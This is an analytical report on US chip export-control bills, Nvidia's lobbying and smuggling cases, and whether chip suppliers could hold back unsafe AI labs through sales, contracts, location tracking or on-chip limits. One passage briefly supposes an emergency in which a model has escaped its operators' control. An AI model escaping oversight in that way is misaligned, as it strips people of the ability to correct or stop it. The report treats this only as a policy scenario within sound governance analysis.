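The Chip Security Act would let the government choose how strictly to check where chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections of data centers, statements from companies or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said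 Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. If his account is right, Nvidia let its trade association raise a technical objection that its own representatives did not share.

On 30 November, before any law required it, Nvidia announced that AI clouds outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it. A legal requirement could help Nvidia, because customers who dislike tracking would find it harder to switch to an American competitor whose chips aren't tracked.

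The Remote Access Security Act addresses a gap in current export rules, which mostly control where a chip goes, not who uses it over the internet. A Chinese company that cannot import a Blackwell chip can often rent one legally in Malaysia. The cloud companies that would have gained from the GAIN AI Act could lose from this bill if they rent to Chinese customers abroad. Nvidia could also lose, because those companies buy its chips. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026.

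The MATCH Act would restrict upstream suppliers and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Faisal reports that ASML, one of those suppliers, expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. During negotiations, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get US permission. That change helps ASML, but nothing published so far shows that ASML's lobbying caused it.

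Lawmakers added the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to the defence bill in July, and Beijing objected that such controls threaten global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, and he gave it on 3 December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) describes this as the first sign of his support.

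The measures were not yet law on 7 December, when IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Banks was urging the Senate to pass them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the bill.

### What suppliers spend on lobbying

US companies have to report their federal lobbying costs every quarter. Nvidia reported about $640,000 for 2024, a small sum for a company of its size, while Amazon and Microsoft each reported $10 million or more. Nvidia's total rose several-fold in 2025, when it was fighting both the H20 rule and the GAIN AI Act.

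At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, the GAIN AI Act. Lobbying reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but don't divide the spending among them, so nobody outside Nvidia can confirm how much it spent against the bill.

Lobbying reports also miss much of a supplier's influence, because a dinner between a chief executive and the president may cost almost nothing and trade associations report their spending separately. Few companies have Nvidia's access to the White House, however much they spend. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Trump called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence from Nvidia in November, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return.

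Even $5 million of lobbying is small beside the possible sales. Huang estimated in 2025 that China's AI chip market would be worth about $50 billion a year. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would earn back $5 million from about $6.7 million of extra sales, which is little more than an hour's sales at that rate. But in a shortage, Nvidia could sell most of the chips it sells to China to someone else. Lobbying for access is therefore most profitable when Nvidia has chips that only China wants, as it did with the H20, or when supply catches up with demand.

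### Smuggling cases

Some companies have evaded the licence rules. In October 2025 Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. They admitted using false paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million of the money to China.

Other alleged cases are larger. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. The prosecutors alleged that the company had bought about $2.5 billion of servers. Federal agents have also arrested the owner of a technology reseller over an alleged $300 million scheme, according to a headline linked in Martin (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*.

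Court cases probably reveal only a small part of the smuggling. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024. The total is very uncertain, and their range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The Hao Global case involved roughly 5,000 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each.

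Prosecutors in these cases have not accused Nvidia of taking part. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He thought the diversion happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to server makers, and he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. A Justice Department official told Newsweek the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

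In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China. Huang's denial covers only what Nvidia believed about its customers, and a supplier that asks few questions is less likely to learn that a customer is a smuggler.

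Nvidia earns as much from a smuggled chip as from a legal one, so it has some reason not to check too closely who is buying. That reason is weak during a shortage, because an honest buyer would take the same chip. It will become stronger if supply catches up with demand, because a smuggler's order would then be an extra sale.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia-powered computing, is the customer that worries lawmakers most. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology and that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies avoid the export controls. Nvidia said at the time that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no sign of diversion. Reuters reported in November 2026 that the US government still suspected Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. No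 court has ruled on these suspicions.

Nvidia's board opened an inquiry that month into Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The relationship raises the question of whether Nvidia checked Megaspeed as strictly as other customers, which no public finding has answered. Huang told senators that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about only from recent news reports. This suggests that Nvidia's earlier checks were incomplete, but not that anyone at the company knew of a crime.

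Anyone who moved restricted chips into China without a licence broke US law, but if the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers used them remotely, that may have been legal. Scott told the hearing that there were reports of both practices. Location tracking would help detect the first but not the second, so lawmakers who want to stop both need rules on remote access too.

### How much policy suppliers have changed

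Several government decisions have followed suppliers' lobbying, but the evidence that the lobbying caused them varies.

| Decision | Evidence of a supplier's influence | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| H20 licences, August 2025 | Strong: Trump described bargaining with Huang | About $50 million of sales in the following quarter |
| GAIN AI Act dropped, December 2025 | Fairly strong: Nvidia lobbied, but the White House was also opposed | Suppliers still choose whom to serve first |
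| H200 licences, January 2026 | Moderate: Huang had pressed Trump for access to China | Less than 1% of data center revenue in the July quarter |

Nvidia's Chinese licences produced few sales, and it may have gained more from the withdrawal of a rule that mainly concerned other countries. The rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Nvidia attacked it publicly, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Nvidia can now sell large numbers of chips to those countries. But Microsoft, Oracle and several foreign governments also objected, so Nvidia deserves only part of the credit.

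Lobbying has also failed on important points. Nvidia could not prevent the H20 rule of April 2025, and it has never won permission to sell its most advanced Blackwell chips to China. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that both companies were asking the White House to remove or soften the chip measures in the defence bill. If they were, they had not succeeded by early December.

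Nvidia may no longer be fighting the ban very hard. Banks told Huang at the hearing, "now you're saying you're for it", which implies that Huang had dropped his opposition. The ban would cost Nvidia little at first, since its forecasts already assume no sales of data center accelerators in China, but it would cost more if Beijing changed its mind within the 18 months.

Nvidia has had the most success persuading the president and his officials, who can grant or refuse a licence without a vote. Congress is harder to persuade, particularly when the public is paying attention. In a Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on the day of the hearing, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, the president's support will no longer be enough to get Nvidia a licence to sell Blackwell chips to China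 during the ban.

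## Whether suppliers could hold back unsafe AI

Export rules already stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to some customers. A supplier could in principle also refuse to sell to a lab because the lab is building a model it cannot control. The idea comes from research on how governments could use computing power to govern AI.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Frontier training runs are detectable because they need thousands of accelerators and a lot of electricity. Chips are also excludable, because a seller can keep them from a particular buyer, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Computing power is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and the operations they perform. A few companies also control the hardest steps of production,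 such as chip design and lithography. A government can use these properties to see who is building powerful AI, steer chips towards useful projects and enforce limits on dangerous ones.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how a government could enforce a rule on large training runs. Firmware, the basic software stored on a chip, would occasionally save a copy of the model's parameters. The lab would keep records of how its training produced them, and an inspector could later check the saved copies against those records. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. The system would not cover ordinary consumer devices.

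A supplier has much less authority than a government. It can keep chips from a buyer, but it cannot search a data center or demand a lab's training records unless a contract allows it.

### Five conditions for a chokepoint

A supplier can hold back an unsafe lab only if the lab has few other sources of chips and would need a long time to switch. The supplier must also see how the lab uses its chips, be able to act after the sale, and be willing or legally required to act.

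| Condition | Nvidia | Google | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few alternatives | Mostly: two-thirds of late 2025 shipments | Partly: a fifth of shipments | Yes: makes most advanced chips |
| Slow to replace | Yes for OpenAI, less so for Anthropic | Yes for Anthropic during a shortage | Yes, for almost everyone |
| Sees how labs use chips | Little | A good deal in its own cloud | Almost nothing |
| Can act after the sale | Weakly, through software and support | Yes in its own cloud, weakly elsewhere | No |
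| Willing or obliged | Obliged only by export law | Unclear, and its own lab would benefit | Obliged only by export law |

TSMC has the most control over production but knows the least about the labs. It knows how many wafers Nvidia orders but not which lab will use the chips, so it could hardly slow one lab without slowing Nvidia's other customers. A lab that designs its own accelerator is easier to single out because the manufacturer knows whose chip it is making.

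Google can see more because many of its TPUs are in its own data centers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that cloud companies already record which accelerators a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network traffic those accelerators need. Researchers have used such signals to train programs that recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested these programs on customers who disguise their work.

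Even a program that detected undeclared AI training with 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company checks 1,000 clusters, 20 of which are running undeclared training. A program that is right 95% of the time in both groups would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980. Only 28% of the 68 flagged clusters would be real cases, so the company would still need people to investigate. Even a correct flag would show only that a customer was training a model, not that the model was dangerous.

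Nvidia warns investors that it has no physical control over its products after it sells them and must rely on its customers' and partners' compliance programmes. Large orders could alert Nvidia to an unusually big training cluster, but not to what a lab plans to do with it.

None of the three suppliers is clearly willing to act. If Google cut off Anthropic over safety, outsiders would doubt its motives because Google's own lab would gain customers. Huang told the Senate in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. He had said earlier that labs should close if they cannot contain their experiments, but he did not promise to withhold chips from them.

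### Refusing or delaying sales

A lab that can buy no more chips still has all the chips it owns or rents. If the world's installed computing power doubles every nine months, as recent growth implies, then without a stop:

computing power after t months = today's computing power × 2^(t ÷ 9)

If sales stopped completely, labs would therefore miss one doubling of their computing power after nine months and two after eighteen. They would have half and then a quarter of what they would otherwise have had, but no less than when sales stopped.

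If only one supplier stopped supplying chips, the effect would be smaller. The table sets today's computing power at 1 and assumes that suppliers keep their late 2025 market shares and that owners retire no chips.

| Who stops selling | After 9 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| AMD only | 1.95 | 3.85 |
| Nvidia only, and rivals replace half its chips | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia only, and rivals replace none | 1.3 | 2.0 |
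| Every supplier | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If Nvidia stopped supplying chips for eighteen months and nobody filled the gap, the world would end up about nine months behind. If rivals replaced half of the missing chips, the delay would be less than four months. Rivals could probably replace some of them, because Nvidia's stop would free TSMC production lines and memory that Google, AMD and Amazon want.

Labs could also soften the effect by moving chips from customers to research. A lab that uses a third of its computing power for training could double that share by diverting half of the computing power that serves its users. This would make up for one lost doubling, though the lab would lose revenue and annoy its customers.

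The effect of stopping deliveries also depends on whether the factories keep running. If they do, suppliers will have a large stock of chips to release when the stop ends, and computing power could then rise as fast as customers can find buildings and electricity. Stopping production too would avoid this jump, but suppliers would still owe money for the parts they had ordered.

Refusing to supply a single lab would be a stronger threat. The lab's computing capacity would stay flat while its competitors' quadrupled in eighteen months, so it might accept a safety demand to avoid falling so far behind. But labs mostly rent chips from cloud companies. Nvidia would have to persuade Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and the AI clouds not to serve the lab, or write that restriction into their purchase contracts. The cloud companies would have little reason to agree, since they would lose a large customer.

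### Safety terms in contracts and financing

A supplier that finances a lab can ask for something in return. In Ohio, Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent in exchange for near-exclusive use of Nvidia systems. It could have asked for outside safety audits, prompt reports of serious incidents, or tests before each large training run.

Nvidia cannot easily add such terms to the 4.25 gigawatts it has already agreed to support. But it can choose whether to support the next 3.8 gigawatts, so it could attach conditions to that support.

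The value of the guarantee limits how much Nvidia could demand. By Huang's estimates, a gigawatt costs $60 billion, of which about $20 billion goes to things other than Nvidia's products. For 3.8 gigawatts, that portion comes to $76 billion. If the guarantee cut the interest rate on that sum by three percentage points, it would save $2.3 billion a year. OpenAI would probably accept audits that cost $50 million a year, but it would give up the guarantee before accepting a delay that cost $5 billion a year. Nvidia could demand more if lenders refused to finance the site without its support.

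Safety terms could therefore lead to better testing, but they probably wouldn't bring about a long halt. A supplier would still have to decide what counts as a failed test and then enforce the penalty against one of its largest customers.

### Withholding software and support

A supplier can also stop helping a lab that already has its chips. If computing power doubles every nine months, the 50% speed-up that Huang credits to Nvidia's engineers equals about five months of growth. A lab that lost this help would miss future gains but keep the software it already had, and its own engineers could do some of the same work.

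A supplier that withheld updates could make a lab less safe. Updates fix security flaws as well as improve speed, and a thief who stole an advanced model through an unrepaired flaw would face none of the lab's restrictions. A supplier that wanted to pressure a lab would do better to withhold performance improvements and keep sending security fixes.

Google can act more directly when a customer uses TPUs in Google's own cloud, by ending the customer's access. Cutting off Anthropic would interrupt businesses that rely on Claude, and Anthropic would probably treat it as a breach of contract. Ending access makes sense in an emergency, such as a model that has escaped its operators' control, but is much too drastic for a dispute over the quality of a safety test.

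### Checking where chips are

Location verification relies on the fact that signals take time to travel. A server sends a message to the chip, and the chip answers with a cryptographic key that only it holds. The time between the two sets an upper limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Beijing is roughly 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 45 milliseconds. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. The method gives only a rough position, but that is often enough to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country.

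According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), researchers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated the method as highly feasible but expected it to take two to four years.

Nvidia first presented its tracking software as a convenience for customers. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes an optional update that Nvidia had shown privately but not yet released. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets customers monitor their GPUs' power use, errors and health. The software can read this information but cannot change how a GPU operates.

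That software, Fleet Intelligence, is no longer optional for AI clouds outside the United States. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is a small part of the installed base, since Amazon alone is adding 2 million. Bloomberg describes the new compliance programme as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

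Government rules can make customers want tracking. In November the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes a reseller whose customers in Malaysia would gladly install the tracking software if it helped them get approval.

Location verification was designed to detect chip smuggling, and a chip in a permitted country can still be used to train an unsafe model. But Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence also measures power use, memory traffic and the connections between chips, which researchers have used, among other signals, to recognise training. With a customer's permission, Nvidia or an auditor could use this data to check what a lab had declared. Nvidia has not announced such a use, and customers currently control the data.

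### Chips that enforce limits

A more ambitious idea is to build the limit into the accelerator. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers argued for this in an influential 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security. A chip could, for example, perform a fixed number of operations and then stop until its owner obtained a new licence. An authority could refuse a licence to an owner who broke the rules, without having to find or seize the chip.

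Ansari compares three ways to build such a meter:

- **Many small locks.** Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each check the licence. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but each one is physically exposed.
- **One guard.** A separate processor in a sealed case would watch everything that enters and leaves the accelerator. The case is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.
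- **Existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations to help engineers find faults. Using these counters would be cheapest, but their designers did not intend them to resist tampering.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned, proposes a sealed hardware guard called a flexHEG. The guard could prove that a lab had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing the lab's model or data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also describes retrofitted hardware and changes to firmware or software, which could be ready sooner than a new chip.

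FlexHEGs do not yet exist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI, calls them conceptual and recommends simpler steps in the meantime. One is the licence described above. Another is to limit each chip's high-speed connections to a fixed set of other chips, so that an owner could not join many small clusters into one large enough for frontier training.

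Older accelerators are a problem for any of these designs. The H100 has some protection against owners reinstalling earlier firmware, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this is probably too weak, so new chips could be necessary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests placing sensors and separate, secure chips beside existing accelerators. These could compare a data center's power use with the work its operator has declared.

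| Measure | State in December 2026 | Can it stop a chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | In use | Yes, if the cloud company ends access |
| Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs | No |
| Location from signal delay | Prototype for the H100; Nvidia developing its own | No |
| Sensors beside existing chips | Proposed | No, but they could reveal a breach |
| Operation limits and licences on the chip | Proposed, with no working prototype | Yes |
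| FlexHEGs | Proposed | Yes |

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. By that estimate, if work began in January 2027, the controls would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Rapid growth would help the new chips become most of the world's computing power. After four years of nine-month doublings, accelerators from before the change would provide only about 2.5% of the total. But together they would still have as much computing power as all the world's accelerators had when the first controlled chip went on sale. A developer who gathered a large number of them could avoid the controls and train a model that matched recent frontier models, which is why Shavit's plan also includes tracking chip sales.

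### What suppliers have restricted before

Nvidia has limited how customers use its chips, usually for commercial reasons. Since late 2017, the licence for the software that runs its gaming cards has barred most uses in data centers. Nvidia argued that the cards were not built for demanding data center work, but the rule also protects sales of its more expensive data center GPUs. A supplier can therefore use a software licence to restrict hardware it has already sold. Large companies have reason to comply because Nvidia could sue them or refuse future orders, but small operators are hard to detect.

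In 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers could not get them, Nvidia made new cards run at about half speed if they detected a common type of mining. Users had fully defeated the limit by the following year. Frontier labs have more money than those miners and could gain far more from removing a limit on AI training. But they are few and well known, unlike the many anonymous miners, and a lab caught tampering could lose its supply of chips.

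Nvidia also stopped direct sales to Russia and closed its business there after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In its filing, Nvidia linked the decision to sanctions and export controls by the United States and other governments, so it was not a purely private choice. Russia was a small market, so refusing it cost Nvidia far less than refusing OpenAI would.

No chip supplier is publicly known to have made a lab meet a safety condition before supplying it. The published terms of the largest deals contain no such condition, but companies keep most contracts secret, so this is weak evidence that none has ever existed. Cloud companies' standard terms forbid some harmful uses, such as spreading malware, but do not require a lab to show that it can control its model.

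The closest precedent involves Microsoft, which rented computing to OpenAI and was its largest investor. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the supplier, Microsoft, had itself tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India without the board's approval.

### The dispute over kill switches

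*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from August 2025, is Nvidia's fullest argument against built-in controls. Nvidia argues that a remote off switch would give hackers and hostile governments a single weakness to attack, and points out that hospitals and air-traffic systems also use its GPUs. It compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for your parking brake.

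In the post, Nvidia also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993. The chip gave officials a way to read users' messages, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia concludes that governments should not ask companies to add weaknesses deliberately, but it accepts optional software that customers control.

If two-thirds of the world's accelerators shared one shutdown mechanism, a single flaw could disable many of them at once. Designers could reduce this security risk by requiring several independent parties to approve a shutdown, and by leaving the mechanism out of chips for hospitals and games. Sastry and colleagues also recommend excluding small-scale computing from controls.

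Nvidia's argument is weaker against measures that cannot turn a chip off. A location check shows an auditor where the chip is, and the customer knows about the check. Nvidia has also made the distinction between optional software and imposed control less clear by making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers.

China's reaction shows that even proposing such features can hurt sales. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the Chinese regulator's claim that American experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips. In its filing, Nvidia attributes this suspicion, which discouraged customers from buying the H20, to American bills that would have required built-in features but had not become law.

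Nvidia now has few data center sales in China to lose, but other governments could also worry about an American company that can track or stop their computers. An agreement that included China would require equipment that both sides could inspect. Ansari argues that this equipment has to show clearly when someone has tampered with it, much like the seals international nuclear inspectors use, but does not have to be impossible to break.

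### Private power and competition law

Nobody elected Huang or Google's Sundar Pichai to decide which labs may continue. A supplier could also use safety as an excuse to punish a customer that bought rival chips, or to help a lab in which it owned shares. It could make such abuse easier to spot by publishing its conditions in advance, applying them to every lab and letting an independent body judge disputes, but it would still have chosen the rules.

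Suppliers already make private decisions that affect the whole industry, such as who receives scarce chips and which labs receive financing. Refusing to consider safety in those decisions is also a choice. This weakens the objection that safety conditions would give suppliers a new kind of power. But their existing power doesn't give them the expertise to judge a frontier model or a reason to judge it fairly.

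Competition law treats a supplier that acts alone very differently from several that agree to act together. In the United States, a company can generally choose its own customers, a principle the Supreme Court set out in a 1919 case about the soap maker Colgate. A company with monopoly power has less freedom, especially if its refusal to sell protects that monopoly. The European Commission considers Nvidia probably dominant, so in Europe it would need an objective reason to treat one lab worse than another.

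If Nvidia, Google and AMD agreed to refuse the same lab, courts could treat it as an illegal boycott even if the companies sincerely wanted to prevent harm. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of American engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The court said such arguments should be made to Congress.

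Suppliers can cooperate in ways that carry less antitrust risk. They can jointly ask Congress for a rule, because US law protects lobbying even by competitors. They can also share technical testing methods without agreeing on whom to serve. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve some voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. It is uncertain whether the Act would cover an agreement to slow AI, which would in any case need the government's support.

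### Better algorithms and other suppliers

A lab can make progress without more chips by finding methods that need less computing. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year. By the end of an eighteen-month stop in sales, a lab's existing chips could do 2.8 times as much useful work as at the start. If the lab would otherwise have quadrupled its chips, they could have done 11.3 times as much. The stop would leave the lab with a quarter of the effective computing it would have had, but with more capable models than it had at the start.

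A stop would probably also slow the search for better methods, because researchers test their ideas on accelerators. The size of this effect is uncertain, since labs short of chips would have more reason to look for methods that need less computing power, and some useful experiments need few chips.

Greater efficiency also brings dangerous abilities within reach of smaller developers. Sastry and colleagues list specialised models that need little computing power as one limit of their approach. Such a model could be dangerous without needing a cluster large enough for a supplier to notice. Holding back chips is therefore most useful against the largest new models, and it becomes less useful as people learn to reproduce those models with less computing power.

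If Nvidia refused to supply a lab, Google or Amazon could win the order and show that its chips suited frontier work. Chinese labs could turn to Huawei, which is beyond the reach of American suppliers and rules. Huawei makes too few chips to be a good replacement now, but a long halt by other suppliers would give it time to catch up. Ansari warns that chip production may not stay concentrated for much longer than the controls would take to develop.

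### Acting alone and acting under orders

Stopping sales for nine months would cost Nvidia about $260 billion in gross profit at its October pace, or 7% of its November market value. It might recover some of that later, but customers who had moved to TPUs would be slow to return. If a government ordered every supplier to stop, Nvidia would lose the same sales but wouldn't lose customers to rivals. An order would also make antitrust claims harder to bring and would often excuse Nvidia for breaking its contracts.

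Judging by the past few years, suppliers obey government orders even when they lose money by doing so. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the US government restricted its H20 chip in 2025. In 2020 the US government barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, then its second-largest customer. It had this power because TSMC's factories use American technology. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. Huawei did not launch a phone with an advanced new processor, made by SMIC, until 2023, so the order delayed a determined and well-funded company by about three years. No supplier is known to have voluntarily given up a customer of that size for the sake of safety.

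Political pressure has a similar effect before any order arrives. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) describes a private session in which House lawmakers questioned Huang for more than 11 hours. Nvidia had made its tracking tool compulsory for foreign AI clouds the day before. However, the lawmakers were investigating Nvidia's dealings and national security, not whether American labs could control their models.

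Existing US export law would not help with an unsafe American lab, because it covers chips that leave the country and foreigners' access to technology, not a cluster that OpenAI builds in Ohio for its own use. Congress would have to pass a new law, or officials would have to use a power intended for something else. A government could also act too late, or hesitate to slow domestic labs while foreign ones continued.

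Suppliers could shorten that delay without refusing to sell to anyone. A government that decided to limit training in 2029 would need reliable meters on accelerators that companies had designed years earlier. Nvidia or Google could start building and testing such meters now, and leave the decision to use them to elected officials. The meters would take some engineers' time and perhaps 1% of a chip's area. Building them would require some willingness from the supplier, but far less than turning away a large customer would.
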